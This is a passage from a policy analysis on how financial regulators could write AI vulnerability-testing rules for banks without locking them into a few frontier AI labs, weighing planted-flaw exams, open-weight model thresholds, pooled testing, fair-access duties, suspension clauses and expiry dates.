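The best argument for direct oversight is that a single bank learns very little about its supplier. Even a bank with a contractual right to audit a lab has only a few specialists able to do it, and hosting a hundred separate audits would take the lab's engineers away from their work. One overseer can question a lab once on behalf of all the banks. It can also see patterns that no single customer would notice, such as a fault that appeared at 30 banks in the same week or two labs relying on the same data centre.

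Critical suppliers do need oversight. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reported that suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures in the EU's first annual count. In August the three European authorities called for a more consistent supervisory approach to the cyber risks of advanced AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). If a lab answered to one overseer, it would at least receive a single set of recommendations.

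Oversight could also make it easier for customers to switch labs. Under DORA, overseers assess whether customers can move their data and applications to a competitor. A bank's record of dismissed findings is the kind of data that keeps it with one lab. An overseer could recommend that labs let customers export this record in a standard format. A lab could refuse, but it would have to publicly justify refusing something many of its customers wanted.

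Some suppliers seem to welcome designation. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes the London Stock Exchange Group as welcoming its own, and the AI companies that spoke to Andries were apparently interested too. Unlike the SEC's recognition of rating agencies, designation gives a company no exclusive right to serve banks, but it may reassure customers. Morgan Lewis expects some providers to argue that because regulators are watching them, customers need fewer controls of their own. If banks accepted this, oversight would replace some of the checks it was meant to add to. Banks would still be legally responsible for managing their suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) makes the same point about British firms.

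There are also few overseers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025) put the EU's new oversight staff at about 30, or fewer than two for each designated company. Assessing a frontier model takes skills that supervising cloud providers does not, and the labs pay people with those skills much more than regulators do.

The largest gaps concern what providers charge and which customers they accept. DORA does not require a provider to accept a customer, and its transition period protects only banks that already have a contract. The closest the act comes to regulating price is requiring providers to help during an incident for free or at a cost agreed in advance. An overseer could therefore know why a lab had turned down a savings bank or tripled its fee, but could not change either decision.

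Competition law can be used against excessive prices, but it works slowly. In May 2017 the European Commission opened an investigation into the drug company Aspen over steep price rises for cancer medicines that patients could not easily replace. Aspen agreed to cut its prices by 73% on average, and the Commission made that commitment binding in February 2021. If a bank had to test quarterly and waited that long for relief from a lab's fee, it would have paid the fee for about fifteen tests.

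## How could a requirement be written to limit dependence?

Once a rule obliges banks to buy from a lab, supervisors can do little about its prices or its choice of customers. They have more influence beforehand, when they draft the rule. Suppose a regulator adopts this clause for a mid-sized bank:

> The bank shall test its critical systems each quarter with the most capable available model.

In early December 2026 the bank would probably have to apply for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber or Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, depending on which benchmark the regulator trusted. Either lab could refuse it. Cheaper models, open-weight models and human testers would not satisfy the clause, and the bank might have to change supplier whenever another lab took the lead. A regulator could improve the clause in several ways, but each has a drawback.

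### Judge the results

A regulator can let the bank choose its own tool and check how quickly the bank finds and fixes flaws. No product then gains value from being on an approved list, so the labs don't get the regulatory licence that rating agencies had.

The US government already does this for repairs at its own agencies. On 10 June, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, issued a binding directive that requires federal agencies to repair the riskiest flaws quickly and lets them defer the others. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy. CyberScoop reports that when a flaw meets all four of the directive's risk criteria, agencies must fix it within three days and also check whether an attacker has already got in. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines, so it is too early to judge the results.

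CISA's deadlines cover only the repair of flaws. To also test how well a bank finds them, an examiner could plant flaws in the bank's test systems and count how many it finds. The examiner needs to plant enough flaws to tell strong banks from weak ones. Suppose one bank finds 80% of flaws on average and another finds 50%. If the examiner plants five and the pass mark is three, the stronger bank passes 94% of the time and the weaker one 50%. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 14, the stronger bank passes 91% of the time and the weaker one 6%.

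Writing and placing the flaws takes skilled staff. Testing 110 banks twice a year, with 20 flaws per test, would take 4,400 flaws a year. If each took half a day, the work would occupy about ten specialists full time.

Banks could also learn to pass the exam without becoming safer. A bank that compared its test systems with the originals would spot every planted change at once, and artificial flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The examiner could make this harder by having a trusted employee hide the flaws among ordinary code changes, with a block that stops them from reaching customers. As a second measure, the examiner could time how long banks take to repair real flaws, which is harder to rehearse.

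### Set a bar that open-weight models can reach

Some regulators would still prefer to approve models, because checking a name against a list takes less work than running exams. They could limit dependence by requiring only the capability that leading models had some months earlier, so that open-weight models, which lagged by four to seven months in July, would qualify. Banks would then always have access to a model whose supplier could not withdraw it or hold out for a higher price.

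Any requirement based on benchmark scores may soon stop working. Adrian and colleagues point out that Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard set of hacking tasks, which can therefore no longer show whether a newer model is better. On a test of exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview scored 84% and the previous best model 15.2%. A pass mark of 50% on that test would have excluded every model in March and admitted only one lab's in April. Adrian and colleagues also warn that supervisors who rely on benchmarks or developers' own certificates may underestimate what the models can do.

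A public body could write new tests, keep them secret and replace them often. The EU is building two institutions that might help, but neither has that job. One is an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, planned for 2027 under the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July. It will mainly assess the dangers that models pose to society, and it will not certify them. When the plan came out, the Commission had not said which models it would assess or which benchmarks it would use, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*.

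The second institution is a secure platform for testing how well AI does security work, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will run with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is closer to what a bank regulator needs, but participants will bring their own tools and methods, so their results will be hard to compare. The action plan schedules it for the last quarter of 2026, while a European Commission (2026) factsheet gives 2027. It was still at the planning stage in early December.

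### Require two unrelated models

Testing with a second model protects a bank against the blind spots of the first and against losing its supplier. This need not take more computing, because the bank can split the same number of runs between the two models. Suppose that each of two equally good models always misses 10% of flaws, that these blind spots are unrelated, and that each run has a 30% chance of finding any other flaw. Ten runs of one model miss about 12.5% of all flaws, while five runs of each miss about 6.3%. If both models had exactly the same blind spots, splitting the runs would find no more flaws than using one model.

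Using a second model would raise a bank's costs other than the test runs, because the bank would need a second contract, a second approval and staff who understood both models. To spare small banks, a regulator could require the second model only for payment systems and internet-facing software.

More seriously, the rule could strengthen the labs. If only two labs qualify and every bank needs both, a bank can no longer threaten to leave either one. In the earlier pricing example, a bank that could choose between two labs paid at most $1.9 million for its tests. If it needed both, the two labs together could charge up to $7 million, the full value of compliance to the bank.

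The regulator can avoid this by letting the second search come from an open-weight model or a team of human testers, which several security companies could supply. It would also have to define "unrelated", because models from different labs can share training data and two American labs answer to the same government. The regulator could ask each supplier to declare whose models it trained on, but the answers would be hard to check. Measuring how often two models miss the same planted flaws would be more reliable.

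### Pool the testing for smaller firms

For a small bank, the obstacles are price and access. Quartz (2026) reports that Mythos Preview cost $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text or code) it read and $125 for every million it wrote, five times as much as Claude Opus 4.7. A run that read 480,000 tokens and wrote 64,000 would cost $20, so a thousand runs would cost $20,000. If 100 savings banks used the same banking program and each paid for a thousand runs, they would spend $2 million in total. If they split the cost of a single thousand-run search, each would pay $200.

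Sharing one search would expose all 100 banks to whatever it missed. But the pool could use part of the savings to run five searches with different models and testers, which would cost $100,000, or $1,000 a bank. Each bank would still have to check its own settings and any code it had written.

Banks began pooling their findings informally soon after Mythos Preview appeared. The Star's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) quotes a source who said that large banks had been sharing data and that smaller ones lacked the processing power to use the model. In May, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, Anthropic allowed its partners, including JPMorgan Chase, to share findings with regulators and industry peers. A small bank therefore learns of a flaw only if a larger one chooses to share it.

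The public version in the United States is Gold Eagle, the federal clearing house for software flaws. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports from across industries. In September the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that companies take part voluntarily, and that Gold Eagle removes duplicates, checks the reports and discloses confirmed flaws through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for CISA. There appears to be no public count of how many repairs it has led to.

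Companies have reasons not to share the security flaws they find. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the scheme's success depends on how much industry trusts it. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Spies and criminals would also want to steal a collection of unrepaired flaws. A testing requirement could reduce the legal risk by barring supervisors from punishing a bank over a flaw it reported and repaired on time. The clearing house could reduce the danger of theft by deleting the details of each flaw as soon as firms had installed the patch.

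Pooling does not end dependence on the labs. National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that officials confirmed Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos. But a government that buys for thousands of firms can negotiate better terms than a savings bank can, and if it loses access to one model, it can make a single switch for all of them.

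Europe's testing platform would help small banks less, because participants must supply their own access keys and pay their own costs. A bank that no lab had given access to a restricted model could test safely on the platform, but not with such a model. The Commission's action plan comes closer to public testing by encouraging member states to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of trusted private security companies, for scanning and automated penetration tests. The Commission also promises to explore joint purchases of access to frontier models.

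### Oblige labs to serve firms on fair terms

Pooling helps a firm that a lab has turned away, but a regulator could also try to stop labs from refusing. There is a precedent in the mobile phone industry, where standards bodies usually ask the owner of a patent that a technical standard depends on to license it to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This keeps one patent owner from holding up the whole industry, but disputes over what is fair can last for years. Unwired Planet sued Huawei over such licences in London in 2014, and the UK Supreme Court did not settle the case until 2020.

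The EU has chosen a milder approach for frontier models. In its action plan, the Commission complains that labs often don't explain how they choose customers. It promises a blueprint by the end of 2026 that sets out security conditions, a simpler route for applicants, and criteria for admitting different kinds of organisations. The blueprint will place no new obligations on the labs, so they could ignore the criteria.

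A lab would have a strong security argument against a binding duty to supply its models, because every extra customer gives criminals another place to steal access, and a small bank with weak controls may be an easy target. A foreign lab could also decide not to offer its best model in a country that imposed the duty. A regulator could address the security argument by limiting the duty to firms that meet published conditions, and by letting a lab refuse a firm if it gives a reason and the firm can appeal.

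Regulators could avoid much of the conflict with foreign labs by writing the testing rule so that a model counts towards the requirement only if its maker has promised fair terms. A lab that declined would break no law but would lose the customers who have to buy testing to comply. This works only if banks have another way to comply, since otherwise the lab's refusal would make the requirement impossible to meet.

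Regulators could require a lab to charge compulsory customers no more than it charges similar customers who buy by choice, such as software companies. Under this rule, regulators would not have to calculate a fair price. A lab that tried to overcharge banks would have to raise the price for its voluntary customers too, and they could leave.

The terms should also let customers warn others about what they find. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US House of Representatives, told American Banker that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic reportedly gave its partners this freedom in May, but a lab that grants it voluntarily could later withdraw it.

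### Suspend the duty when access is lost

A testing rule can state in advance what happens if a lab or a government withdraws a model. CISA's directive is a useful precedent. Risky Bulletin's *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules* explains that an agency gets more time to patch a flaw if it reduces the danger by taking the affected system off the internet or disconnecting it from its network.

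In the earlier example of the June suspension, 18 of 78 banks missed a 30 June deadline because they lost access to their model. If the rule had extended the deadline by the 19 days without access, they would have had until 19 July. Even if all 18 had restarted their 14-day tests on 1 July, when access returned, they would have finished by 14 July.

An automatic extension weakens the rule, because a bank that was behind schedule might welcome losing access to the AI, or describe a minor outage as a major one. The bank's code would also remain unsearched while attackers kept working. The regulator could require immediate notice, closer monitoring during the gap and a maximum extension of, for example, 60 days. After that, the bank would have to use another method.

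The Commission intends its access blueprint to include contingency measures for the EU in case a provider or a foreign authority withdraws a model. These measures could help with finding a replacement, but they would not keep a bank from breaching the testing rule that applies to it.

### Give the rule an expiry date

American agencies took thirteen years to remove credit ratings from their rules after section 939A required them to. If a testing rule expired after three years unless the regulator renewed it, supporters would have to make the case for keeping it. Before renewing it, the regulator could publish how many firms relied on each model, what they paid, and how many flaws their tests found that cheaper methods had missed.

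Expiry dates can also end useful rules by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some lawsuits and enforcement when they share information about cyber threats. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, after Congress failed to renew it before a government shutdown. Congress later extended it, but only until 30 September 2026, less than three months after Gold Eagle began asking companies for such information. Wiley Rein advised companies to look for other protection, such as contract terms, in case it lapsed again.

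An approaching expiry date also gives banks a reason to delay spending in the hope that the rule will disappear. A regulator could reduce both problems by starting the review a year early and letting an expired rule become a supervisory expectation. Banks would still have to explain how they tested, but would not have to use a particular method.

### The clause rewritten

The bank's original clause could become:

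A rule for banks could have examiners place 20 flaws in a bank's test systems twice a year. The bank would have to find at least 14 within ten working days and repair each within five days of finding it. It could use any tool or tester, but for its payment system it would have to use two from unrelated suppliers. For software that other firms also use, it could rely on a shared search. If the bank lost a tool through no fault of its own, its deadlines would move back by the length of the loss, up to 60 days, but it would have to tell its supervisor within two days and monitor the affected systems more closely. The rule would expire after three years unless the regulator published a review of firms' reliance on each supplier and renewed the rule.

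| | "The most capable available model" | The rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who can supply the tests | The leading lab, or whichever labs the regulator treats as equal | Any lab, a security company with an open-weight model, or human testers |
| A lab rejects the bank | The bank may have no lawful way to comply. | The bank uses another supplier or joins a shared search. |
| A government suspends the model for 19 days | The bank breaks the rule if its deadline falls too soon. | It switches suppliers or takes 19 more days. |
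| A rival releases a better model | The bank may have to buy it. | The bank can keep its tools while they still pass. |
| What the supervisor checks | Whether the bank used the right model | How many flaws the bank found, and how quickly it repaired them |

The new clause could still favour one supplier if only the leading model could find 14 of the planted flaws. Before setting the pass mark, the regulator could have an open-weight model and a team of human testers take the exam. If neither could pass, the tool-neutral rule would in practice require firms to use a restricted model.

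Banks might also all choose the same lab because its model seemed the safest way to pass. The rule on payment systems limits that concentration where it would do the most harm. For other systems, the clause relies on the three-year review, which might come too late.

### The alternative of no requirement

A regulator could instead push banks to patch faster, enforce basic controls and practise recovering from attacks, without requiring AI testing. Banks would then not be forced to buy from the labs. Most authorities took this approach in 2026, and there are good arguments for it.

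Patching is urgent because attackers can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes. The ESRB warns that current models can work backwards from a patch to an attack in much less than a day. Suppose a bank receives 100 serious patches a year and attackers have a working exploit one day after each release. If the bank takes 30 days to install each patch, every flaw is open to a known attack for 29 days, a total of 2,900 flaw-days a year. Installing patches in five days would cut the total to 400, while searching the bank's own code would not reduce it.

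FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing information about cyber threats, advises firms to assume that attackers are already exploiting every flaw or soon will. It recommends cutting repair deadlines from weeks to days and joining schemes in which software makers give customers early access to fixes. A frontier model can't do this work for a bank that has no process for installing patches. Crisanto and colleagues write that firms should not expect AI defences to make up for underinvestment in the fundamentals.

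Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer of Bankwell Bank, a small American bank, similarly argued in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that a model that finds flaws much sooner mainly benefits banks that can act on them just as fast. An adviser quoted in the article suggested that banks outside Anthropic's programme write contracts requiring suppliers to warn them about new flaws before a patch is ready.

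The Star's sources expected the extra work of faster patching to take bank systems offline more often, and the ESRB warns that hurried patches can cause outages. Recovery drills help because a bank that has practised restoring its payment system can do so after a bad patch as well as after an attack. Adrian and colleagues add that dividing networks into separate parts can keep an intruder in one part from reaching the rest. None of these measures depends on a particular lab.

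Supporters of a requirement reply that the weakest firms are the least likely to follow advice. Authorities have recommended quick patching for years, yet organisations fully repaired a smaller share of critical flaws in 2025 than in 2024. In the ESRB's mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models against smaller banks and other firms with weak security. If those firms do little to improve their security, some of the harm falls on their customers and the banks that deal with them.

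This is a good argument for making some duties binding, but it does not show that frontier-model testing should be one of them. A regulator could make repair deadlines compulsory for banks, as CISA has done for federal agencies, and then add planted-flaw exams only for banks that had met the deadlines for a year. The weakest banks would have to improve their repair process, which fails them most often, and no bank would have to buy a model to comply.

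Supporters also argue that banks may come to depend on one or two labs even without a requirement, as they did with cloud providers, and would then lack the waivers, second supplier and review that a requirement could include. Three-quarters of the firms in the Cambridge survey already used OpenAI's models, so the danger is real. But regulators can measure and limit concentration without requiring anyone to test. DORA already requires firms to register their technology suppliers, and supervisors could ask banks that choose frontier models to plan for losing them. Banks that use the models voluntarily also remain free to leave, which strengthens their negotiating position more than most protections a regulator could write.
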